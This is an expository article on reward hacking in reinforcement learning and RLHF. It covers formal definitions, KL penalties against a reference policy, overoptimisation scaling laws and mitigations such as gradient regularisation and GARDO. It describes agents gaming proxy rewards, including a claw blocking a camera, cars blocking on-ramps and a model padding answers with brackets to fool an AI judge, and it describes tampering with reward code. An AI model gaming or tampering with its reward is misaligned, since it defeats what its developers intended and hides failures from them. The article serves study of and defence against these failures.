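# Reward hacking near a reference policy, explanations of reinforcement learning policies, and constrained policy optimisation

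## Proxy rewards, reference policies and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have applied the method to video games, traffic control and insulin dosing, and companies use it to shape how large language models answer their users. Its weak point is the reward, because an agent can score well and behave badly when the reward only approximates what the designers want. This failure is called reward hacking. The usual safeguard keeps the agent's behaviour close to a trusted starting point, the reference policy. Designers can also try to explain the trained behaviour to the people who depend on it, or set explicit limits on what the agent may do.

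### States, actions and return

A state describes the agent's situation at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do in that state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. These states, actions and probabilities, together with a reward for each pair of state and action, form a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, the state can be the user's prompt and the action can be the whole answer.

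Training aims at the return, which adds up rewards over time and counts later ones for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, multiply the sum by 1 − γ so that the weights add up to one. For a policy π and a reward function R the return is then

J(π, R) = (1 − γ) × the average of [R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

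The occupancy measure uses the same weights to count visits instead of rewards. For a state s and an action a,

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the average of [the sum of γᵗ over all steps t at which the agent is in s and takes a]

Every visit to a pair earns that pair's reward, so one can add up the return pair by pair instead of moment by moment:

J(π, R) = the sum over all pairs of μ(s, a) × R(s, a)

For example, a delivery robot spends its first step leaving the depot, for a reward of 0, and then drives its route forever, for a reward of 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, the first step has weight 0.1 and all later steps together have weight 0.9, so the return is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Adding the discounted rewards step by step gives the same return, 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 0.1 × 9 = 0.9.

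In the second formula, the return depends on the policy only through its occupancy measure μ, and it is linear in μ. If one policy's occupancy measure lies halfway between those of two others, its return lies halfway between theirs, whatever the reward function. Most theoretical results about reward hacking build on these two properties.

### Why the reward is nearly always a proxy

The true reward measures what the designers want. For a self-driving car, Laidlaw and colleagues point out, it would have to cover arrival time, passenger comfort, traffic law and more. Several of these are hard to measure, and somebody has to weigh them against each other. More generally, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) write in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that human preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimises an approximation of them. This approximation is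 the proxy reward.

A proxy can closely approximate the true reward and still lead to a bad policy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies proxies that reward an intermediate state as well as the goal it leads to. In its main example, the goal gives a large reward M, but going there commits the agent to a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives M/20 for each step spent in the intermediate state, staying there forever yields a higher average proxy reward than going to the goal, so a policy that maximises the proxy never reaches the goal.

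Designers can write a proxy by hand, such as average speed or the number of software tests passed, or learn one from data. The best-known way to learn one is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a language model already tuned on examples of good answers. They sample pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better answer in each pair. The developers then use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a single score. The Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. A 2-point lead, for example, gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers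 that score highly.

Human judgement prevents the crudest errors, but not all of them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a simulated robot that people rewarded for grabbing a ball with a claw. The robot learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, and people rewarded it because this looked like grasping on the screen.

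Some developers replace the human judges with an AI judge, or with a mechanical check such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that the reward is still a proxy in both cases. An AI judge's blind spots carry over into the reward. A checker that tests only the final answer gives a sound derivation the same score as a lucky guess preceded by invented reasoning.

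A proxy reward is fixed if nobody revises it in response to how the policy behaves. This matters because a designer who notices an exploit can often patch the reward. Whether an RLHF reward counts as fixed depends on the period considered. The reward model typically stays frozen while the policy trains against it, but *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) notes that reward learning and policy training often alternate in rounds. Results about fixed rewards then apply within each round, and apply to the whole process only to the extent that the revisions do not fix the exploits the policy has found.

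### The reference policy and KL divergence

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a procedure in which the reward model is trained on people's comparisons of answers from the starting model. Its scores are therefore grounded in data only near the starting model's usual behaviour, and elsewhere they are extrapolations. This gives designers a reason to keep the trained policy close to the starting one, which then serves as the reference policy (some papers call it the prior or the base policy). Outside language models, the reference policy can be anything the designers trust, such as a model of how people ordinarily drive.

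"Near" needs a measure, and the customary one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions p and q over the same outcomes,

KL(p ‖ q) = the sum over outcomes of p × ln(p/q)

With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when p and q agree exactly and positive otherwise, but it isn't a distance in the everyday sense, because the order of p and q matters. Suppose the reference policy gives a plain answer with probability 0.9 and a flattering one with probability 0.1, and the trained policy gives each with probability 0.5. Then

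KL(trained ‖ reference) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

KL(reference ‖ trained) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

In extreme cases, one order of the KL divergence can be infinite while the other is finite. KL(trained ‖ reference) is infinite if the trained policy does something, however rarely, to which the reference assigns probability zero. If the reference gives each of two answers half the time and the trained policy always gives the same one, KL(trained ‖ reference) is only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, but KL(reference ‖ trained) is infinite.

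RLHF uses the KL divergence with the trained policy first. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is to maximise the reward model's score minus β × KL(trained ‖ reference), where developers choose β. This is a KL penalty, whereas a KL budget sets a ceiling on the divergence. In practice, programs estimate the penalty for each token (a word or a piece of one) from the difference between the two policies' log-probabilities. If the trained policy gives a token probability 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.1, the penalty is β × ln 5, or about 1.6β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that requiring a policy to stay near its starting point also limits how much it can learn.

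### Hackable and unhackable proxies

Informally, reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward. A common example is the boat in a racing game that circled to collect bonus items and ignored the track. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects such cases, separates flawed scoring rules from environments with bugs or missing constraints, but describes the boundary as fuzzy because the rules and environment together specify the task.

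Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A pair of reward functions is hackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the return under one reward function and lower it under the other. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy return never lowers the true return. The definition deliberately makes no assumption about which policy training will reach, because deep reinforcement learning can't be relied on to find the best policy, or any particular one.

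Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, while the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either always or never cleans each room, the proxy is unhackable, because any change that raises the proxy return raises it by at least 1, and neglecting the kitchen lowers the true return by at most 1. If the robot can randomise, the proxy becomes hackable. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, so its proxy and true returns are both 0.6. Another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen, for a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 1.5. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy return by 0.1 but lowers the true return by 0.9.

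Return is linear in a policy's occupancy measure. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are its occupancy measure, a reward function corresponds to a direction in that space along which the return rises at a constant rate. Given two reward functions, any policy with room to move on every side can be changed slightly so that its return rises under one and falls under the other, unless the two directions are the same or one reward function gives every policy the same return and so has no direction.

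Skalse and colleagues also give a non-geometric argument for policies with memory. Suppose a pair of reward functions is unhackable and neither gives every policy the same return. Take a policy that is best under both and one that is worst under both, and mix them by tossing a weighted coin once at the start. As the weight on the best policy goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's return rises steadily from worst to best under both reward functions. Any other policy therefore matches some mixture in true return and some mixture in proxy return. Suppose a policy matches the mixture with weight 0.3 in true return and the one with weight 0.7 in proxy return. The mixture with weight 0.5 then has a higher true return and a lower proxy return than that policy, so the pair is hackable, which contradicts the assumption. The two weights must therefore be equal for every policy, so both reward functions rank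 all policies identically.

The policy needs memory to store the result of the coin toss, because choosing left or right once in a hallway and sticking to it is very different from choosing afresh at every step. The same conclusion holds for policies without memory, and the paper's geometric proof covers any set of policies that has volume. Over all stochastic policies, an unhackable proxy is either constant across policies, and therefore useless, or equivalent to the true reward, and therefore hardly a proxy. (The abstract mentions only the constant case.) Considering only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because both sets still have volume. For finite sets of policies, a non-trivial unhackable partner always exists, but training a neural network shifts probabilities by small amounts, so a finite list of policies describes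 it poorly.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and that optimising them without limits is unsafe. They also call their own definition arguably too strict, because it counts behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward as a violation, even though an unexpectedly good outcome is no cause for concern. Nor does a hackable pair of proxy and true rewards guarantee that hacking will occur. The theorem rules out finding a safe proxy by careful simplification, but it doesn't distinguish a good proxy from a terrible one, because nearly all proxies are hackable under the definition.

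### Correlation under the reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of reward hacking on how people choose proxies. A designer has some ordinary range of behaviour in mind and picks a quantity that tracks the goal within that range. They call a reward function a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, each weighted by that policy's occupancy measure. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

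Their traffic simulation puts a small number of autonomous cars among human drivers. The true reward is negative total commute time, the proxy is average speed, and the reference policy is a standard model of human driving. Under that model, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so speed passes the first part. Training on speed alone then produced cars that blocked the motorway on-ramps. Average speed rose because motorway traffic flowed freely, but drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward, in thousands, fell from −2.28 under the reference policy to a median of −57.38 over five training runs. A policy trained directly on the true reward reached −0.93, so it was possible to improve on the reference policy.

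A proxy reward can correlate well with the true reward under the reference policy and still allow reward hacking. In an invented example where the proxy is speed, the reference policy spends half its time in flowing traffic (speed 60, true reward −20) and half in congestion (speed 30, true reward −40), and never blocks a ramp. The proxy and true reward are perfectly correlated under this policy. Blocking a ramp gives speed 70 and true reward −200, but this doesn't affect the correlation because the reference policy never does it. A policy that always blocks the ramp raises the average proxy reward from 45 to 70 and lowers the average true reward from −30 to −200.

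The same pattern appeared in simulations of pandemic policy and insulin dosing, in a small gridworld, and in RLHF with a large reward model standing in for human judgement. In each setting, the proxy correlated positively with the true reward under the reference policy, but the true reward fell after training on the proxy. These settings were chosen largely because earlier work had already found reward hacking in them, so the results show that the definition fits known cases, not that hacking is common. The definition also led to a proposed penalty on changes in the occupancy measure. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition.

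### Two awkward cases

A definition of reward hacking should handle a proxy that is the true reward with its sign reversed. Optimising this proxy does terrible damage, but it was never a sensible approximation. By the standard of Skalse and colleagues the pair is hackable, since the proxy reverses the order of any two policies that differ in true return. Average speed is hackable by the same standard, so the definition can't separate a reasonable proxy that fails from an absurd one. Under the correlation-based definition, the reversed reward has a correlation of −1 and doesn't qualify as a proxy, so optimising it doesn't count as reward hacking. That matches ordinary usage, though it leaves out the harm caused by an accidental sign flip. The definition also sets a very low bar for what counts as a proxy, since a correlation of 0.01 is enough.

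Training on a proxy can also give a disappointing but harmless result. Suppose the reference policy has a true return of 10, the best possible policy has 20, and training on the proxy produces a policy with 12 that gets a higher proxy score than the best policy. This pair of reward functions is hackable by the definition of Skalse and colleagues, although training raised the true return. By the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, no hacking has occurred, because 12 is more than 10. If the reference policy had a true return of 13, the same trained policy would count as hacking.

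Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to this dependence. They argue that the reference policy is a free choice, so falling below a very good one need not mean harm. A single threshold also gives no scale, so a true return of 9.9 can get the same label as one of −1,000. They propose a scale with two fixed points, the value of deploying no agent at all and the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. If these are 10 and 0, a return of 9.9 lies one per cent of the way down and a return of 2 lies eighty per cent of the way. However, the lower point is hard to determine. They calculate it exactly only for a toy grid and argue for it informally in Minecraft. Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold remains the natural one for judging a safeguard built around a reference policy, because a designer who could have deployed that policy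 unchanged has lost something by doing worse.

Some flaws in a proxy lead to less true reward without fitting either description well. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses a bad output whose proxy score is above the starting policy's average but below the best output's score. The best output still has the highest proxy score, but training can stall near the bad output first, so true reward rises more slowly than it might have.

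### Wrong goals and corrupted signals

Reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation and reward tampering need different fixes, so treating them as synonyms is a mistake. Wang and colleagues list the last two among the synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking.

In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct but the policy learns the wrong goal from it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent gets a reward of 10 for collecting a coin and 0 for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they had learned to go right, so they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the result in *Goal Misgeneralization*.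 The reward already matched what the designers wanted, so improving it could not have helped. However, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

The proxy reward at the moment of failure distinguishes a faulty reward from goal misgeneralisation. When the cars block the on-ramp, the proxy is high and the true reward is low, whereas both are low when the CoinRun agent runs past the coin, because there they are the same function. The diagnosis is harder with large models. Ngo and colleagues cite a conjecture, which they label speculative, that InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, answered questions about how to commit crimes because of goal misgeneralisation rather than a faulty reward.

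An agent tampers with its reward when it interferes with the process that produces the reward rather than with the task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes interference with the reward function itself from interference with the information that reaches it. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use it to set the score directly and stop playing, which would be tampering with the reward function. Finding a high-scoring but pointless way to play within the rules would be ordinary gaming, which the paper excludes from its definition of tampering.

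Skalse and colleagues doubt that reward hacking and reward tampering can be sharply separated. If the state description includes the program's memory and sensors, a reward function could in principle penalise any interference with them, and tampering becomes a special case of hacking. The example of the claw in front of the camera supports their view. Ngo and colleagues present it as reward hacking, but the claw earned its reward by spoiling the image people used to judge it, which fits the description of tampering with the reward's inputs just as well.

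## What a penalty for leaving the reference policy does

The policy that best meets the usual RLHF objective has an exact formula, which shows which exploits the KL penalty can hold back and which it can't. With r(y) for the proxy reward of a response y to some prompt, the objective is

the average of r(y) − β × KL(trained ‖ reference)

### The best policy under the penalty

The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy reward:

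π*(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) contains a compact proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β × [ln π*(y) − ln reference(y) + ln Z]

Put this into the objective and the reference terms cancel, which leaves

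objective = β × ln Z − β × KL(trained ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every trained policy. The second lowers the objective unless the trained policy equals π*, so π* is the only optimum.

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another shows how their odds change:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [reference(y₁)/reference(y₂)] × exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β)

A large β keeps the odds between two responses close to what they were under the reference policy, while a small β lets the difference in reward dominate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that a response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward.

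The penalty and the KL budget lead to the same policies. No policy with at most the divergence of π* can have a higher average proxy reward, because its objective would then be higher too. Each β therefore corresponds to some budget.

### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives a plain answer with probability 0.900, a better answer with probability 0.099 and an exploit with probability 0.001. Their proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 10, and their true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The proxy is right about the first two and badly wrong about the third. The formula then gives these optimal policies:

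| β | Plain answer | Better answer | Exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 1.108 | 1.098 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.868 | 0.123 | 0.009 | 1.205 | 1.113 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.780 | 0.142 | 0.078 | 1.844 | 1.063 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.097 | 0.029 | 0.874 | 8.894 | 0.155 | 5.67 |

With β = 4, the better answer gains probability and the exploit remains rare, so the true reward rises slightly. With β = 2, the true reward falls below that of the reference policy. With β = 1, the exploit takes 87 per cent of the probability and the true reward falls sharply. The proxy reward rises each time β is lowered, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement.

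Even the best β in this example, about 3.7, gives a true reward of 1.114, barely more than the reference policy's 1.098. If the proxy gave the exploit its true reward of 0, β = 1 would give 1.230. A penalty strong enough to suppress the exploit also prevents most of the improvement that an accurate reward would have allowed.

### The penalty as Bayesian updating

The optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and renormalises to give a posterior probability. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) propose this reading in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the strength of the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Their derivation assumes that rewards are never positive, so that exp(r(y)) can serve as a probability. For example, if r(y) is the log-probability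 that a text is inoffensive and β = 1, the optimal policy is the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

In the three-response example, the prior odds of the exploit against the plain answer are 1 to 900. With β = 1, the reward difference of 9 counts as evidence of e⁹, or about 8,100 to 1, so the posterior odds are about 9 to 1 in favour of the exploit. With β = 4, the same difference counts as evidence of only 9.5 to 1, and the posterior odds are about 1 to 95. Raising β means trusting the reward less, but it discounts the evidence about every response equally, so it also weakens the evidence that the better answer is better.

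For a policy that always gives one response with reference probability p, the KL divergence is ln(1/p) and the penalty is β × ln(1/p). The penalty is 6.9β for a response with reference probability 0.001, and each further factor of ten in rarity adds 2.3β. For a given β, the penalty depends on how rare the response is under the reference policy, not on its quality. A brilliant answer with the same reference probability and proxy reward as the exploit would also receive 87 per cent of the probability with β = 1, and less than 1 per cent with β = 4. If the reference policy already uses an exploit a tenth of the time, the penalty for always using it is only 2.3β.

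Korbak and colleagues were mainly concerned with a different failure, which they call distribution collapse. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or shares it among several if they tie. This happens even with a perfect reward, and it destroys the variety and fluency of the original model. The penalty prevents the collapse because its optimum spreads probability over everything the reference policy might write. They also distinguish choosing a bad target distribution from failing to reach the chosen one. Reward hacking is a failure of the first kind, so a better training algorithm would only bring the policy closer to the wrong target. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

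### How true reward rises and then falls

Measuring the effect of the penalty requires a true reward, and collecting enough human judgements is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a synthetic set-up that later researchers have often copied. A reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges, and its score, the gold reward, counted as the true reward. This model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these choices, and then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against the proxies.

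They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Under both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

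best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a sets how fast the gain grows at first and b sets how soon it turns into a loss. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, with a gain of 1, and the gain is back to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, where it still predicted well. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so policies could be optimised further against them before the gain turned into a loss. A larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

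Random noise in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, an answer that scored 2 points above average on the proxy would have an expected gold reward 1 point above average. Optimisation would raise gold reward only half as much as proxy reward, but it would never lower gold reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. A reward model might learn that longer answers are better, for instance, because they were better within the range of lengths it was trained on.

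Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. In the runs that did, the penalty produced a higher proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably improve gold reward at that divergence. It made the policy settle closer to its starting point, much as stopping training early would have. The higher proxy reward is unsurprising given the formula for π*, since the penalty selects the policy with the most proxy reward for its divergence, and the formula has no term for true reward. The researchers warned that the result might depend heavily on their training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent versions, so even the runs without a penalty were somewhat constrained.

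The same rise and fall appears without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) inverts the formula for π*, treating β × ln(trained/reference) as the reward of a response, and trains the policy directly on people's comparisons. The unknown Z cancels because only the difference between two rewards matters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the summaries. Win rates eventually fell as divergence grew, and models with the loosest penalties often had their highest win rates after a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement learning curve of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates, though a quadratic in d fitted them about as well. With IPO, one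 of the related methods, the largest model (6.9 billion parameters) showed little or no decline.

### Preference data and the KL budget

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped but reported no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one in September 2026. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they prove that

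gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses, and p is the fraction of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The proof assumes that true rewards are independent and Gaussian, that the reference policy's choices do not depend on reward, and that nobody uses knowledge of the rewards to pick which pairs to compare.

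The first limit comes from how far the policy may move from the reference. Picking the best of N random responses moves it about ln N nats, and the best of N Gaussian draws lies about σ × √(2 ln N) above the average. A policy allowed to move K nats can therefore gain about σ × √(2K). The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the comparisons contain no information about any others. However far the policy may move, it can do no better than find the best of those 2pM.

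For p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the second limit is ln 2,001, or 7.6 nats, and the gain is at most 3.9σ. A million comparisons raise the limit to 9.9 nats and the maximum gain to 4.5σ. Ten times the data therefore increases the maximum gain by about 14 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset, a reference policy and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the maximum, and within about √2 of it when both the budget and the relevant data are large. The gap exists because their construction compares every pair in a fixed set of responses, so M comparisons rank only about √(2M) responses. If the comparisons are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, the result has the same form with a different constant.

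In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold reward. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each trained proxy, the researchers found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 per cent for a line in √M and 57.1 per cent for a line in M. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimisation method, the line in √(ln M) explained between 94.7 and 99.2 per cent of the variation.

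The data are stronger evidence for slow growth than for a square root specifically. A line in ln M, without the square root, explained 99.0 per cent of the variation for the smallest proxy and fitted slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy. The square root fitted better for the two larger proxies when the labels were clean. The experiments used no human preferences and trained no policy. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers by the exponential formula for π*. The gold rewards they checked were not exactly Gaussian, but the pattern still held. The model leaves out heavy-tailed errors in the reward, which are a separate danger.

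The theory explains why gains stop but not why true reward falls. In the construction, the proxy reward of each response is its expected true reward given the comparisons, and optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward. A fall must come from a proxy that uses its data less well, as trained reward models evidently do.

The result suggests that the budget K should grow with ln(pM), so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. A smaller budget gives up some improvement, and a larger one adds risk without increasing the improvement the data can support. However, developers can't calculate the budget from this formula, because p describes an idealised model and they can't measure it in a real dataset. A budget that suits one method also may not suit another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for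 a similar improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither reward. Developers therefore need an independent check, such as fresh human judgements, to find where quality starts to decline. A single badly mis-scored response can also make the right budget much smaller than the amount of data suggests, as in the three-response example, where it is about 0.02 nats.

### Training without the penalty

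Developers who train against a learned reward model typically keep the penalty, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Practice varies more when the reward comes from a mechanical check. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes that DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two published recipes for training models to reason, omit the penalty. They rely on clipping, which limits the size of each update but not the total distance from the starting model. The recipes for GLM-4.5 and Olmo also omit the penalty, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilise training.

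Where developers do use a penalty with such rewards, it is often weak. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value of β and describes 1 as far above the usual range. Suppose the reward is 1 for passing the check and 0 for failing. With β = 0.04, the optimal policy's odds of passing are e²⁵, or about 72 billion, times the reference policy's. If the only way to pass were an exploit with a reference probability of one in a billion, the optimal policy would use it about 99 per cent of the time. Actual training can stop far short of this optimum and may never sample so rare a response, and these limits do more than the penalty to prevent the exploit.

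A third practice is to keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. If training reached the optimum each time, every round would multiply the probabilities by exp(r(y)/β) again, so i rounds would have the same effect as a single round with the weaker penalty β/i. In the three-response example, four rounds with β = 4 would end at the β = 1 policy, with its true reward of 0.155. In experiments, resetting the reference has sometimes done better than simply weakening the penalty, and one explanation involves the shape of the reward around the trained policy.

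### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes that many exploits are sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot. For example, an AI judge might give a wrong answer top marks because of some stray brackets. If the true reward varies smoothly, two nearly identical responses can't have very different true rewards, so a large gap between their proxy scores means the proxy is wrong about at least one of them. A policy on a broad, flat peak produces fewer such pairs.

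The method favours flat peaks by penalising the squared length of the gradient, the vector that gives the direction of parameter change that raises the proxy return fastest and the rate of that rise. Because computing this penalty exactly would be slow, the program approximates it by taking a small trial step along the gradient, computing the gradient again and using the difference between the two. In one experiment, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers. The objective has no term that keeps the policy near the reference.

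The researchers compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Qwen 2.5 models. One version of the training used a rule that checked the answer and its format. The other replaced the check of the answer with a small AI judge, which had access to the correct solution. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each trained model solved:

| Reward and model size | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
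|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| AI judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| AI judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

These results help explain why practice is divided. With the rule, the KL penalty made the smaller model worse and hardly affected the larger one. With the judge, the larger model almost stopped solving problems when trained without regularisation, and the penalty prevented this collapse. In its runs with the judge, the smaller model added excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags, which raised the judge's score.

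Gradient regularisation also did best in an RLHF experiment with general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano compared each answer with a reference answer. With it, a model with 3 billion parameters won 59.2 per cent of the comparisons, against 52.8 per cent with the KL penalty and 44.2 per cent with neither. In a separate summarisation task, resetting the reference raised the win rate of a model with 1 billion parameters from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent, and no fixed value of β matched that. Late in each round, after the reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers. This supports the flat-peaks explanation, but resets did not improve results for one of the four models tested.

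The mathematical argument assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise and a meaningful distance between actions, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. The paper also acknowledges that a reward peak can be flat and still wrong. A reward model that overrates a whole style of answer, rather than a few odd strings, could have such a peak, and gradient regularisation might then steer the policy towards it. The experiments found no case of this, but they covered only small models.

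### Penalising only the doubtful samples

Image generators have the same problem, because a score for one feature of a picture is a poor measure of the whole. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text legibly. Without a penalty, the text improved but the pictures became noisy, with blurred backgrounds. They use the odds formula above to argue that only samples with misleading proxy rewards need a penalty, and that penalising the rest slows learning for no benefit.

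The method finds doubtful samples by ranking each image within its batch by the proxy reward and by two other reward models. An image is doubtful if it ranks much higher on the proxy than on the other two. The KL penalty applies only to the most doubtful images, about 10 per cent of the batch. The method also resets the reference policy when the divergence passes a threshold or after a set number of steps, and it gives extra weight to good images that differ from others made for the same prompt.

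After 600 training steps, text accuracy, the proxy reward, had risen from 0.58 to 0.93 without a penalty, to 0.86 with an ordinary penalty and to 0.92 with GARDO. On HPSv3, a separate model of human preferences among images, the original generator scored 9.70. The generator trained without a penalty scored 8.11, the one with an ordinary penalty 9.89 and the one with GARDO 9.75. On this task, GARDO kept nearly all of the gain in text accuracy and avoided the loss of quality. A second task rewarded correct numbers and positions of objects. GARDO and training without a penalty both reached a proxy score of 0.95, but GARDO's HPSv3 score was 9.27, below the original generator's. The ordinary penalty led to a lower proxy score, 0.81, and a higher HPSv3 score, 10.17.

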